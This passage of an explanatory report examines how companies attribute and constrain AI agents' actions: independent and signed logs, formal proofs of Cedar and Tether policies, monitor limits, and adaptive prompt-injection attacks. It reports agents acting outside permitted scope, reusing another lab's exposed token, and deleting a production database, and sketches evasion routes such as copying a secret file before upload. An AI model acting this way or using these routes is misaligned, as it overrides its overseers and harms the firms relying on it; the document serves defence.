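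The company's claim about November takes much less evidence to refute than to support. One payment missing from a complete approval log refutes it. To support it, the auditor must match every payment to an approval and have reason to believe that no payment bypassed the gateway, as one made directly with an old key would. The bank statement is therefore an even better check on payments, because it includes those that never passed through the gateway. A company has no such statement for information an agent has read, so it has to rely on the database's own log.

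Zhao also requires the company to settle four things before the auditor opens any records: the policy and its version, the actions and period covered, the records and who writes them, and the rule for reaching a verdict. Otherwise, the company could respond to an unapproved payment by deciding that the claim never covered that kind of payment.

Zhao gives the example of a document agent that may email attachments outside a firm only after a person approves the recipient and the file. For one email, the agent's chat window recorded a user's confirmation, but the authorization server had no approval. The confirmation didn't count as authorization because the agent's own interface wrote it, so the email refuted the firm's claim. The confirmation also couldn't show what the user understood.

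In another part of the example, the gateway recorded four emails from the agent's account, but the agent's signed log contains only three. The agent may have sent the fourth by another route, its log entry may have been lost, or a person may have used the same account. The gateway's independent record can't show which of these happened, because the account is shared. The gateway would also have to record which program sent the email.

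Zhao's example is invented, and nobody has yet tested the method on a working system. Zhao does cite a related experiment, from a preprint by Dai and colleagues, in which researchers omitted or fabricated 28 entries in a log kept by an agent's harness. A tamper-evident chain over that log flagged none of them, while a log kept outside the harness flagged all 28.

### Signed and chained records

*Agent Authenticator* (Ganesan, 2026) proposes a separate program that holds an agent's keys and signs its requests to other services. The agent can't log in anywhere without this program, so the program can record every such request without watching the rest of the computer. Each record includes the agent, the person whose mandate it is using, the action, the target and the outcome, including refusals.

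A mandate is a signed statement from a person that limits what the agent may do. Each request is marked to show whether it falls within the mandate and whether a person approved that specific action. The $2,400 payment would be marked only as within the clerk's mandate, and the $7,000 payment would also be marked as approved by the clerk.

The program links its records with a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if the data changes. If *r*ₙ is the latest record and *h*ₙ₋₁ the previous fingerprint, the new fingerprint is

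*h*ₙ = H(*r*ₙ, *h*ₙ₋₁)

If somebody later edits record 40, its fingerprint changes, and so does every later one. A person who controls the whole log could recalculate them all, but each request also carries the latest fingerprint to the service that receives it. If the payment service received the fingerprint for record 45, the recalculated one won't match. The program also periodically registers fingerprints with an outside service and sends a regular signal, so an interruption leaves a visible gap.

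The records cover only part of the clerk's afternoon. If the invoice agent used the authenticator, both of its payments would have signed records. The browser agent would probably leave none, because it used a session that was already open. The design can also record local actions that need no credential, such as editing a file, but the agent's harness reports them, so these records have the same weakness as any log the agent keeps about itself. An administrator can also stop the authenticator. This would leave a visible gap in the records, but no evidence of what happened during it.

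The authenticator checks which program is requesting a signature, but Ganesan acknowledges that most desktop operating systems can't prove the program's identity. The check is ordinary software, so an attacker with administrator rights can defeat it. Ganesan hasn't built the full system and reports no measurements.

People can already log in with passkeys, which require a gesture such as a touch each time. If the vendor database required a passkey before every change to a bank account, the company would have evidence that somebody was present for the change. This would help most with edits like the clerk's, which otherwise look the same as a browser agent's. It wouldn't show whether a person or an agent filled in the form, and requiring a gesture for every small edit would bring back approval fatigue.

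### Guessing from behaviour

When a company's records don't show whether a person or an agent acted, it may look at how the work was done. If twenty vendor records changed in ten seconds, probably nobody typed the changes by hand. Long pauses, corrected typing errors and mouse movements suggest a person, but none of these signs is proof. A person can paste prepared data or run a macro, and an agent can work slowly because its model responds slowly or because somebody told it to pause.

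As with the model reviewer, false alarms can outnumber correct flags. If people make 2,000 edits in a month and agents make 40, a timing test that catches 90% of the agents' edits and wrongly flags 3% of the people's will flag 36 edits by agents and 60 by people. The company would need a set of edits whose authors it already knew to measure those error rates.

A company that guesses wrong about whether a person or an agent acted may blame an employee for an agent's mistake, or believe a dishonest employee who blames an agent for a theft. Timing is useful for deciding which sessions to investigate, but a company shouldn't discipline anyone based on timing alone.

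### Finding the owner of an outside agent

The company's inventory doesn't help when the agent belongs to someone else. If an unknown agent sends the accounts mailbox hundreds of payment requests a day, the company can see the messages but not who is running the agent. The firm that hosts the agent's language model knows which account pays for the model calls, but it can't tell which of its many customers' sessions produced these messages.

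Chocron, Gressel and colleagues (2026), in *Who Owns This Agent?*, propose a way to connect the two:

1. The company reports the agent to an authority, such as the police or a platform's abuse team.
2. The authority puts a distinctive reference code in a reply that the agent will read, and notes the time.
3. The agent passes the code to its model, so the code appears in the model host's log.
4. The authority asks model hosts to search for the code within a short period around that time.
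5. The host that finds it can identify the account, then warn its owner, suspend it or respond to a legal request.

Chocron and colleagues report near-perfect detection of such codes when the agent's operator isn't trying to evade detection. An operator who expects the codes can remove them by having another program rewrite every message first. The researchers therefore also hide signals in features that survive rewriting, such as a customer's mood or the topic of a complaint.

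Many conversations contain an angry customer, so the authority uses a secret combination of writing patterns rather than a single one. In one experiment, the researchers chose five patterns from a set of 30, which allows 142,506 combinations. If the model host counts four out of five as a match, an operator who doesn't know the combination would have to remove 27 of the 30 patterns to be certain of avoiding a match. That would also remove information the agent needs to hold a useful conversation.

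The method only works if a model host keeps logs tied to accounts and agrees to search them. It doesn't work on an agent whose model runs on its operator's own computers. Even a correct match identifies an account and not necessarily a person, since somebody may have stolen or shared the account.

### Detailed logs and employees' privacy

Each of the better methods above requires collecting more information about people. To tell the clerk's phone edit from the browser agent's address change, the company may have to record everything that runs on her laptop all afternoon. GitHub's new feed includes full prompts and responses, and trims them only when a record exceeds 1 MB. Those prompts may include a developer's complaint about a manager or question about an illness.

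The four questions require different amounts of detail. An identity field, a session identifier and an approval record can often show who requested, authorized and executed an action without storing what anyone wrote. Finding out whose content shaped the action may require the email, the agent's context or at least a record of where that context came from. A company can therefore delete the full text sooner than the identity records, unless somebody opens an investigation. Zhao likewise recommends that an independent log keep only the fields needed to reach a verdict, with limits on access and retention.

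Hashes can reduce the conflict further. The mail gateway in Zhao's example stores a hash, or fingerprint, of each attachment. An auditor who has a copy of a file from elsewhere can later check whether it left the firm, so the gateway doesn't have to keep its own copy. This works less well for short or predictable data. Someone with the hash of an eight-digit account number could find the number by trying all 100 million possibilities, unless the gateway adds a secret value before calculating the hash.

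If the company deletes text early and the furniture maker disputes an email a year later, the company may still know that the clerk sent it but no longer have the draft. But if the company keeps everything, a log collected to investigate agents can easily end up being used to measure how fast the clerk works. A reasonable compromise is to require a second person's agreement before anyone opens the text of an employee's session, and to log that access.

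### Whether anyone can divide joint work

The email the clerk sent at 2:40 is harder to attribute because both she and the agent wrote it. Suppose the agent drafted 120 words, including "We will pay invoice 88 on 1 December," and the clerk added "not" before "pay" and sent it. The agent wrote more than 99% of the words, but the clerk made the decision that matters to the furniture maker.

The count can also mislead in the other direction. If the clerk rewrites every sentence of the agent's draft but keeps a wrong invoice number, most of the words are hers. A percentage can't show that the agent made the error and the clerk failed to correct it.

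Current products credit joint work in different ways, and these credits reflect each vendor's design more than who contributed what. Datadog labels an event "Co-authored by user + agent" without showing how much each contributed. Farrag and Saber found that GitHub's cloud agent appears as the author of its commits (saved sets of code changes), with the person who assigned the work as co-author. Claude Code posts replies to reviewers under the person's account, with a label in the text. It names the model as a co-author of its commits by default, but users can turn this off.

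Software teams already record who last changed each line of code, and a company could do the same for emails by saving the agent's draft and the version a clerk sends. Comparing the two separates her edits from the agent's wording fairly well. But it can't show whether she read the sentences she left unchanged, or what she would have written without the draft. The agent may also have copied its wording from her earlier emails. No log can recover these influences completely, so any percentage of authorship would be falsely precise.

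For most purposes, it is enough for the company to keep both versions, record who sent the final one, and treat the clerk and the agent as joint authors. GitHub applies a similar idea to approvals by not letting the person who asked its cloud agent for a pull request approve it. If the clerk and the agent draft a new supply contract together, her manager should review it, however much of it she wrote.

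## Proving that a guardrail holds

Suppose the invoice company tells its auditor that the agent can't pay more than $5,000 unless the clerk has approved the amount. This statement combines five claims, and the company could prove one of them while another is false.

| Claim | How to check it | What the check assumes | What it leaves unproved |
|---|---|---|---|
| The policy says what the company meant | People review the rules and examples of what they allow | The reviewers know what they want | Cases nobody thought of |
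| The rules together imply the stated limit | A solver searches for an allowed action that breaks the limit | The solver works, and the limit is written correctly | Harm from several actions, if the analysis covers one at a time |
| The engine evaluates the rules correctly | A computer checks a mathematical proof about the engine | The proof checker and compiler work | Code that the proof doesn't cover |
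| Every effect passes the engine | Engineers list the routes to each system, close the others and attack what remains | The operating system, network and credentials work as configured | Routes nobody listed |
| The facts the engine reads are true | Someone compares them with independent records | The other records are right | Errors that both records share |

Mathematical proof is most useful for the rules and the engine, because both are written in formal languages. The other claims are harder to prove, since they depend on people, machines and warehouses.

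### Asking a solver for a forbidden payment

Suppose the company writes its payment limit in Cedar, AWS's policy language. As *AutoCedar* (2026) explains, a Cedar rule permits or forbids something, specifies who, which action and which resource it covers, and can add conditions. In this example, the resource is the invoice. Cedar allows a request if at least one "permit" rule applies and no "forbid" rule does.

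```text
// Rule 1: pay approved vendors against an open order
permit (principal == Agent::"invoice-agent",
        action == Action::"pay", resource)
when   { resource.vendorApproved && resource.orderOpen };

// Rule 2: large payments need an approved invoice
forbid (principal == Agent::"invoice-agent",
        action == Action::"pay", resource)
when   { context.amount > 5000 }
unless { resource.clerkApproved };
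```

Both rules look reasonable. Rule 1 doesn't mention the amount because rule 2 deals with large payments, and rule 2 lets approved invoices through because the clerk has already looked at them. The company then writes the limit it promised the auditor as a separate rule:

```text
permit (principal == Agent::"invoice-agent",
        action == Action::"pay", resource)
when { context.amount <= 5000 ||
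       context.amount <= resource.approvedAmount };
```

To check the rules against the limit, an analyser asks a solver for a payment that the rules allow and the limit doesn't. The solver has to satisfy three conditions at once:

1. The vendor is approved and the order is open, so that rule 1 applies.
2. The amount is at most $5,000 or the clerk has approved the invoice, so that rule 2 doesn't apply.
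3. The amount is above $5,000 and also above the amount the clerk approved, so that the payment breaks the limit.

One solution is a $9,500 payment for an invoice that the clerk approved for $7,000. Rule 1 permits the payment, and rule 2 doesn't stop it because the invoice is marked as approved. The company might never have found this by testing, because an unapproved payment of $9,500 fails and an approved payment of $7,000 goes through, both as they should.

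The company can fix rule 2 by changing its exception to `context.amount <= resource.approvedAmount`. Any payment above $5,000 must then be no larger than the approved amount, but a counterexample would have to exceed that amount. No payment can meet both conditions, so the solver reports that no counterexample exists. This result covers every possible amount, including those nobody thought to test.

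A solver may also return cases that never occur in practice, such as an invoice marked as approved with an approved amount of zero. Someone then has to decide whether to change the rule or add an assumption that such records can't exist. If they add the assumption, the proof depends on the database never containing such a record.

AWS's *Introducing Cedar Analysis* describes an open-source tool that compares two sets of rules in this way. Before the fix, it should report the company's rules and the limit as "incomparable", because each allows something the other doesn't. For example, the limit on its own would allow a small payment to an unapproved vendor. After the fix, it should report the rules as "less permissive" than the limit, which is what the company wants.

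The tool also finds rules that have become too strict. In AWS's example, the developers of a photo-sharing app split one long rule into three shorter ones that look equivalent. One of them blocks access to private files, which also stops people from viewing their own private photos.

### How far to trust the analyser

An analyser could itself have bugs. Torlak (2026), in *SymCert*, addresses this for Cedar with Lean, a programming language for writing mathematical proofs that a computer can check. She proved that five analyses AWS uses are sound and complete. Sound means that if an analysis reports no counterexample, none exists, and complete means that every counterexample it reports is real.

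The proofs assume that the solver is correct and that the facts are well formed, meaning that rules and records refer only to records that exist and no group contains itself. A well-formed record can still be false, for example if the database mistakenly lists a vendor as approved.

The proofs for the framework took 505 hours, but Torlak could then write and verify the five AWS analyses in one working day. On eight sample applications, the median query took less than 20 milliseconds to generate and less than 40 to solve, so the company can run such a check every time somebody edits a rule. The analyses found possible mistakes in three of the eight applications.

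### Harm from several permitted actions

The corrected rules still let the agent pay the $7,000 invoice twice, because each payment is within the approved amount. Cedar evaluates each request without considering earlier ones (InfoQ, 2026). The company could include the total already paid in each request, but someone would first have to anticipate the need for it.

Two rules about different actions can also together cause a loss that neither would cause alone. Suppose the agent may pay a vendor only at the account on record. To save typing, the company then lets the agent update vendors' records from their invoices. If a fraudulent invoice gives a new account number, the agent updates the record and sends the next payment to the fraudster.

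A solver can find this case if somebody describes both steps, including how the update changes the record. An analysis of single requests will miss it because the payment does go to the account on record. However, the company can run a simpler check for any rule that lets the agent change an account number, and treat such a rule as a problem.

AgentCap, the capability system described earlier, works out before deployment which pairs of capabilities an agent may hold at the same time, without using a solver. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao applied it to their customer-service policy, which has eight capabilities and therefore 28 pairs. The check found that six pairs were prohibited and that no permitted pair combined access to sensitive data with a way to send it outside.

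The check also found that no agent could ever delete a customer's record, because the prerequisites for deletion conflicted with a rule about which capabilities an agent may hold together. Someone testing only attacks would have missed this mistake, since every attempt to delete a customer's record would have failed. The check also takes a list of legitimate tasks and reports any that require capabilities an agent can't hold together. After a similar correction to the banking policy, all six listed tasks were possible.

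The check doesn't compare amounts, so it wouldn't find the $9,500 payment. It also considers only capabilities held at the same time. If a capability stops counting once it expires, an agent could read a customer's file, wait for its read access to expire, and then get permission to send email while the customer's data is still in its context.

### Whether the engine follows the rules

Even a perfect set of rules needs an engine that evaluates it correctly. *How We Built Cedar* (Disselkoen, Eline and colleagues, 2024) describes how AWS wrote a model of Cedar's engine in Lean and proved seven properties of the model. For example, a "forbid" rule always overrides a "permit" rule, and the engine denies any request that no rule permits. The order of the rules also doesn't matter, so nobody can disable a prohibition by moving it, which was possible in the invoice company's list of eleven rules.

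The proofs apply to the Lean model, but applications run a separate engine written in Rust. To test whether the two agree, AWS generates millions of random policies and requests every day, runs them through both and investigates any difference. The model is about a tenth as long as the Rust code, which makes it easier to read and to prove things about.

Disselkoen and colleagues found four bugs while working on the proofs and another 21 through random testing. Six of the 21 involved policies that changed when the software printed them and read them back in. The Lean model doesn't cover the parser, the code that turns a policy's text into something the engine can evaluate, so a parser error could make a correct engine apply a different rule from the one the company wrote.

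A correct engine can also surprise the people writing its rules. If a rule causes an error during evaluation, Cedar ignores that rule, which is safe for a "permit" rule but not for a "forbid" rule. If somebody misspells `clerkApproved` in the original rule 2, for example, every payment above $5,000 causes an error, so Cedar ignores rule 2 and rule 1 allows the payment. Cedar's validator catches the misspelling, and one of the seven proofs shows that a rule the validator accepts never causes this kind of error. This guarantee holds only if the company runs the validator and sends data that matches the declared format.

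The guardrail adds very little delay. In these tests, the Rust engine took a median of 10 microseconds per decision, and the Lean model took 6. Checking all the proofs took about three minutes, but developers do that when they change the model, so it doesn't delay an agent's payments.

### Tether's proofs about whole runs

*Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) goes further and proves limits on everything an agent does during a run. Tether is for agents that run shell commands. It tries each command on a temporary copy of the file system and records the command's system calls, which are its requests to the operating system. It translates these into 11 kinds of action, such as reading, copying and uploading, and checks them against the policy. Tether keeps the command's changes if the policy allows every action, and discards them otherwise.

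Tether keeps a confidentiality label for each file and one for everything the agent has read. The levels are public, internal, sensitive and secret. One of its limits is that no secret data may reach the agent, and the proof of this is short:

1. At the start, the agent has read nothing above "sensitive".
2. Only reading a file or receiving data from the network can raise the agent's label.
3. The policy denies both if the source is secret.
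4. Each allowed action therefore leaves the agent's label at "sensitive" or lower.

Since no single step can break the limit, no number of steps can. Mathematicians call this a proof by induction. Sistla and colleagues proved that seven such limits hold for a policy of 24 rules, including one that keeps secret data from leaving the local network. They used a language model to write the proofs. Lean rejects any proof that doesn't work, which reduces the risk of relying on the model, but it can't check whether a limit is the one the company intended.

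They also proved four properties of the engine itself. For example, adding a permissive rule can't undo a denial, and an action that Tether denies leaves the labels unchanged. Unlike Cedar's Rust engine, the prototype runs the same Lean code that the proofs are about.

The code that turns system calls into actions has no such proof. To test it, Sistla and colleagues generated random sequences of file operations, carried out each one in several ways, and checked whether Tether reached the expected decision. They also had a model attack the system. Its attacks succeeded 40% of the time at first and never after three rounds of repairs. The engine had applied its rules correctly, but to an incomplete account of what the commands had done. One gap involved hard links, which give the same file a second name.

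In replays of recorded coding sessions, Tether stopped all 344 attacks and interrupted 74 of 1,590 harmless sessions (4.7%). Claude Code's auto mode, which relies on a model's judgment, stopped 91.6% of the attacks and interrupted 9.7% of the harmless sessions. With Tether's policy written into its instructions, auto mode stopped 89.2% of the attacks and interrupted 3.5% of the harmless sessions.

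The comparison favours Tether because it includes only sessions in which Tether could model every action, and because Sistla and colleagues refined the policy on sessions from the same benchmarks. They also say that 28.2% of the sessions in one benchmark and 22.1% in the other can't be judged without understanding the content, for example when an agent puts harmful code into a file it is allowed to edit.

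Sistla and colleagues don't report how long a check takes, so a company can't tell from this work whether Tether would be fast enough for everyday use. They say the tool they used to record system calls slowed their experiments, and they suggest faster ones.

### A copied file and two kinds of tool

Sistla and colleagues give an example that shows how much the choice of tools affects what a rule can do. An agent may read a company's inventory, `servers.csv`, and may upload a status report to an outside website. The inventory itself must not leave the company. The agent takes three steps:

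1. It uploads `report.txt`, which is harmless.
2. It copies `servers.csv` over `report.txt`.
3. It uploads `report.txt` again.

The two uploads are identical requests, so Cedar must allow both or deny both. Dogwood, an extension of Cedar from AWS, can also consider earlier events. If the agent has typed tools, which have a separate field for each detail, a Dogwood rule can deny an upload when two conditions hold:

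- The copying tool copied `servers.csv` to the file that the agent now wants to upload.
- The writing tool hasn't replaced that file's contents since.

This describes the forbidden case exactly, at least for a single copy within Dogwood's default 24-hour window. The source and destination have their own fields, so the agent's wording doesn't matter.

A shell tool has only one field, which contains the whole command, so the rule has to match text within it. A rule that looks for `cp servers.csv report.txt` misses `cat servers.csv > report.txt`, which has the same effect. Adding the second command to the rule isn't enough, because the agent can also write a script that copies the file. A broader rule could block every upload after any command that contains the inventory's filename, `servers.csv`, but this would also block harmless reports, and it would miss a script that builds the filename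 from pieces so that the full name never appears.

Dogwood's rule misses some cases even with typed tools. If the agent copies the inventory to a temporary file and then copies that file over the report, the company needs another rule to cover the two-copy chain. With *m* tools that can copy, a chain of *j* copies can happen in *m*ʲ ways. With three such tools, covering chains of up to four copies takes 3 + 9 + 27 + 81 = 120 patterns, and none of them catches a chain of five.

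Tether uses labels instead, and its rule, slightly simplified, is the same for any number of copies:

```text
on upload(file, destination)
if label(file) is Public then allow else deny
```

When the agent copies the inventory, the copy keeps the "sensitive" label. The second upload fails even after a hundred copies, but the agent can still upload an unrelated public file.

But Tether can only infer what a shell command copied. If a script reads one file and then writes another, Tether treats the second as containing data from the first, even if the script wrote only the date. Commands that search every file on the computer open the secret ones too, so Tether treats the agent as having read them. This kind of mistake caused 17 of the 74 false alarms. A call to a typed copying tool would have specified which file was copied where.

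The invoice company is better off giving its agent a payment tool with fields for the amount and account than a shell that can contact the bank. The payment tool limits the agent more, but the company can write exact rules for it.

### Whether every effect passes the engine

The proofs about Cedar and Tether cover only the actions that reach their engines. Surapani and colleagues apply complete mediation, the principle that every access must be checked, to each tool call. Proving that a company achieves complete mediation would require a complete list of the ways its agents can act. Engineers can show that they closed every route on their list, but not that the list is complete.

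Product documentation describes some of the gaps. AWS's *Temporal policies* warns that policies about sequences of actions don't control requests from a gateway to certain targets in another account or region. If the invoice company moved its gateway to a different region from such a target, its rules wouldn't change and any proof about them would remain valid, but they would no longer control the gateway's requests to that target.

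Tether has to deal with similar gaps inside a single computer. Some operating-system features can move data without the usual read and write requests, so Tether blocks them. It doesn't trace programs that keep running in the background after a command finishes, so a strict policy has to forbid such programs. Sistla and colleagues also list everything their guarantee relies on, including the operating system's kernel, the network proxy and the code that infers actions. A fault in any of these could let a forbidden action through even though the proofs are still correct.

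If the payment service accepts only the gateway's credential, the company only has to show that the service has no other way in, which is much easier than predicting everything an agent might try. This doesn't stop an agent from reading or deleting confidential files, since those actions never reach the payment service.

### What a monitor can't enforce

Fred Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) shows that a monitor can enforce only safety properties if it watches one run of a program and can only let the run continue or stop it. A safety property is a requirement that something bad never happens.

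When the monitor stops a run, it has seen only the events so far. The stop is justified only if those events already break the policy, whatever the program might have done next. The monitor can therefore enforce only policies whose violations occur at a definite moment.

A guardrail that works by stopping the agent can enforce "Never pay more than the approved amount", because a forbidden payment breaks the rule at once. It can't enforce "Pay every valid invoice eventually", because an unpaid invoice might still be paid tomorrow. A 30-day deadline lets the company detect a missed payment, but stopping the agent on day 31 doesn't pay the invoice. The company needs another way to get it paid, such as a reminder to the clerk.

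A monitor that sees only one run also cannot check noninterference, the requirement that secret data make no difference to what outsiders can see. Testing this requires comparing runs in which only the secret differs.

Suppose a rival paper company asks whether the invoice company might switch suppliers, and the agent reads the confidential price agreement before it replies. Here are two agents and what each would write:

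| | Current supplier is cheaper | Rival is cheaper |
|---|---|---|
| Agent A | "We aren't looking to switch." | "Please send us a quote." |
| Agent B | "We aren't looking to switch." | "We aren't looking to switch." |

Agent A leaks information, because its reply tells the rival which company is cheaper, while agent B leaks nothing. But if the current supplier is cheaper, both agents read the same file and send the same reply. A monitor that has access only to this run can't distinguish the two agents, so to be sure of preventing the leak, it must block agent B's reply as well.

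For this reason, the information-flow labels described earlier must err on the strict side, even when the secret had no effect on the reply. The company could run the agent again with different prices and compare the replies, but a difference wouldn't prove a leak, because a language model may word its answer differently each time. Matching replies also wouldn't rule out a leak at other prices.

### Why restricted policy languages matter

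A more powerful policy language than Cedar could describe sequences of actions, but a company that chose one could lose the ability to always check by program whether a guardrail holds. In *Protection in Operating Systems* (1976), Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman studied systems in which users can create new users and files and pass on rights under certain conditions. They proved that, for permission systems in general, no program can always work out whether someone might eventually get a right they shouldn't have.

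Their argument uses a table of who may do what to which object, like the one Anderson drew. If commands can add rows and columns and change the entries, the table can serve as a computer's memory, and each command can carry out one step of a calculation. Someone can then set up the system so that a particular right leaks only if the calculation finishes. A program that could predict every leak could therefore predict whether any given calculation will finish, which Alan Turing proved impossible in 1936.

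The result rules out a method that works for every permission system, but people can still prove properties of a particular system, as Sistla and colleagues did. In a powerful language, though, an automatic search may run forever or stop without an answer. Tether searches for proofs and counterexamples, but because of this limit it may find neither.

Cedar's designers left out features that would make analysis unreliable. A Cedar rule can't run a loop or change anyone's rights, and every evaluation finishes. The analysis covers a fixed set of rules and a single request, and Torlak's translation produces only a type of formula for which an algorithm can always reach an answer.

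The general problem returns if an agent can change the rules or the facts they depend on. An agent that can add members to a group, create other agents and edit vendor records may be able to give itself new rights step by step. Cedar's analyser can show what each group may do today, but not which groups the agent might eventually join. The invoice company should therefore keep its agent from editing policies, groups and account numbers, even if each edit needs only a small permission.

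### Whether anyone can prove intent

When the clerk's manager signs the company's policy, she takes responsibility for it, but the policy may still be wrong. She might sign a limit of $50,000 when she meant $5,000, just as people sign contracts with mistakes in them. The company could count whatever she signs as what it meant, much as a signed contract counts as what the parties agreed, but its claim about intent would then be true by definition, even if the limit was a mistake.

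Formal methods can make such mistakes easier to notice. Sistla and colleagues argue for proving stated limits partly because seven limits are easier to review than 24 rules full of exceptions. A solver can also produce examples for the manager to judge. She may not notice anything wrong with rule 2, but she will probably object if shown a $9,500 payment on an invoice approved for $7,000.

A proof still can't show that rules match what someone intended, because it only compares one written statement with another. AgentCore, for example, can turn an administrator's plain-language description into Cedar rules. According to AWS, it first checks that the rules refer to real tools and parameters, then runs Cedar Analysis on them. Both checks might miss a translation error that changed a $5,000 limit to $50,000. The company could compare the rules with a formal version of the limit, but then somebody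 would have to check that version.

People also learn what they want from a policy by seeing what it does. Sistla and colleagues note that the security community took about five years to develop practical policies for SELinux, a security system for Linux. Companies should expect to revise their agents' policies too, and each revision is safer with a proof that it grants no new permissions.

### Whether anyone can prove that the facts are true

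Facts that the platform produces itself are easier to prove. A running total of payments is right if every payment passes through one engine and the engine adds each amount correctly. The company can prove that the addition is correct, but it also has to make sure that no payment bypasses the engine. A digital signature can also show that an approval was signed with the clerk's key and that nobody has altered it since.

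A policy engine can't directly check facts about the outside world. A rule may allow payment only if the goods arrived, but the engine can read only what the warehouse supervisor entered. If he ticks "received" for the wrong delivery, the record is the same as if the right goods had come. No analysis of that record can reveal the mistake, for the same reason that no one can tell from an agent's own log alone whether it is complete.

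More evidence makes a mistake less likely, but the company still has to trust some source without proof. It could use the carrier's delivery scan to confirm that a parcel arrived and have a second employee check the contents. The carrier may still scan the wrong parcel, and the second employee may sign without looking.

The company can still choose how much evidence each decision requires. The supervisor's tick is probably enough for $2,400 worth of paper, but for a $20,000 machine it may be worth having a second person open the crate before the agent can pay.

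## Tests, incidents and surveys

A proof covers only what somebody has written in a formal language. The invoice company has to rely on observation to find out how well a guardrail works with real emails, stolen credentials and hurried employees. It can use four kinds of evidence, which are easily confused.

| Evidence | What it counts | What the company can learn | What it can't learn |
|---|---|---|---|
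| Benchmark | Successes among attacks the testers chose | Which of two defences does better on those attacks | How often new attacks will work |
| Red-team exercise | Failures that hired attackers find in a set time | A real weakness to repair | That no other weakness exists |
| Incident | A failure that became public | One path that led to harm, and the controls that failed on it | How common such failures are |
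| Survey | What people say about their own firms | What managers believe they have in place | Whether it works |

Suppose the company hires a red team for two weeks. If the team gets a single payment through to a stranger, the company knows that its limits fail. Otherwise, it knows only that these people didn't succeed in that time with the access they had.

Incidents give a skewed picture for a different reason. News reports do not cover a gateway refusing a bad payment, so the public record contains mostly dramatic failures.

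Test results also depend on which stage of an attack the tester counts. OpenAI advises companies to test by hiding harmful instructions in otherwise useful material, following their path to the affected system, and confirming that a boundary limits the outcome. An invoice agent that proposes a payment to a stranger has been fooled, but the platform has still worked if its gateway refuses the payment. Counting only proposed payments therefore makes the platform look worse than it is, while counting only completed payments hides how often the gateway was the last defense.

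### When attackers adapt

Many tests replay a fixed set of malicious texts, which the people who build a defence can study in advance. A real attacker studies the defence and changes the text until something works. A low attack success rate on a fixed set therefore shows only that the defence stops familiar attacks, though most buyers assume it shows more.

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and Sitawarin, 2025) compared fixed and adaptive attacks on 12 published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to produce what its developers trained it to refuse). None of the 12 held up against attackers who adapted. In the part of the study with human red-teamers, they succeeded in every scenario, while the fixed attack succeeded in none.

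*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) found the same problem in newer defences for agents. Some that did best against fixed attacks let up to 50.0% of adaptive ones succeed. The researchers blame training on too few kinds of attack, and defences that judge each piece of incoming text separately instead of checking whether the agent's next step serves the user's task. The 50.0% figure is the worst result, not the average, and the researchers had a reason to show other defences' weaknesses because they were introducing their own.

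These attackers put considerable effort into breaking each defence, and a fraudster who sends the same fake invoice to a thousand companies may not try as hard. But other people can reuse a successful attack with almost no effort, so a company shouldn't rely on its attackers not trying hard.

Adaptive attacks matter most for controls that read text, such as filters and model reviewers. The $5,000 limit at the gateway doesn't read the email, so no wording can get past it. An attacker can still get around the limit by sending three smaller invoices, as the furniture maker could. Buyers should ask for results from adaptive attacks on controls that read text, and for a search of the permitted actions for ways around controls that apply rules.

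### A 1% success rate over 300 attempts

Even an honest success rate can mislead, because it applies to a single attempt. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

With *p* = 1% and *n* = 300, the chance that every attempt fails is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%. The attacker therefore has about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. The accounts mailbox could easily receive 300 malicious emails in a year.

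| Success rate per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 300 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.6% | 63.4% | 95.1% |
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 25.9% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 3.0% |

To keep the chance of any success in 300 attempts below 5%, the company needs an attack success rate below about one in 5,850. Most benchmarks are too small to show that. A defence that stops the attack in all 949 of AgentDojo's combinations could still let through about 0.3% of attempts, using the usual 95% confidence limit. At that rate, the chance of at least one success in 300 attempts is about 61%. Even this calculation assumes that the 949 combinations are independent random samples of future attacks, which they aren't.

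The same arithmetic applies to unintentional errors. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) observe that in many settings, an agent's consistency across repeated trials matters most. An agent that processes 300 invoices a month and gets 99% of them right will still get about three wrong each month.

The formula fails when one attempt affects another or when their outcomes share a cause. Suppose a certain email always fools the agents at 1% of companies and never fools the rest. Sending it 300 times to one company chosen at random still gives only a 1% chance of success, because every attempt has the same result. Sending it once to each of 300 companies chosen at random gives about a 95% chance of at least one success.

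An attacker who learns from each refusal succeeds more often than the formula predicts. If the fiftieth version of an email works half the time, sending that version ten more times will almost certainly succeed at least once. A company can reduce the attacker's chances by blocking a sender after the first few attempts.

Test results can depend on each other too. In July 2026, UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, identified 19 cases in 122 test runs in which an agent acted outside the permitted scope. The 19 cases came from only 10 runs, and most belonged to a single sustained line of activity by one agent. Runs by different companies' models were not fully separate either. According to OpenAI, its model reused an access token that another laboratory's agent had left exposed. Nobody had told the agents exactly how they could use the internet, which UK AISI considers a possible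 contributing cause. Clearer instructions might have prevented many of the cases at once, so it would make little sense to extrapolate from the average of about one case for every six runs.

A second check lowers the attack success rate only to the extent that it catches attacks the first one misses. If the model acts on 1% of malicious emails and the clerk independently misses one in ten of the resulting payments, the combined rate is 0.1%, and the chance that at least one of 300 attempts succeeds is 26%. If the emails that get past the model are convincing enough to fool her too, the rate stays at 1%.

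Enforced limits help regardless of these probabilities. If the gateway controls every payment, the agent can't pay out more than $25,000 without asking the clerk, however many emails arrive in a day.

### Two failures in enterprise use

In four documented cases from 2025 and 2026, controls failed outside a benchmark. Two happened during companies' ordinary use of agents, and two involved agents OpenAI was running internally.

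| Case | Setting | Controls that were missing or failed |
|---|---|---|
| Drift tokens, August 2025 | Enterprise | Binding tokens to their rightful user; noticing unusual use |
| PocketOS database, April 2026 | Enterprise | Narrow token scope; delayed deletion on every route |
| Medicare portal, June 2026 | Laboratory agent, live government system | Limits on outside access; protection of the files; detection |
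| Training run, September 2026 | Laboratory | Network filter; automatic stop |

PocketOS makes software that car-rental firms use for reservations, payments and customer records. On 24 April 2026, its coding agent deleted the production database, the live one that these firms depend on. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* reports that rental firms lost reservations and that some couldn't find records for people who had come to collect a car.

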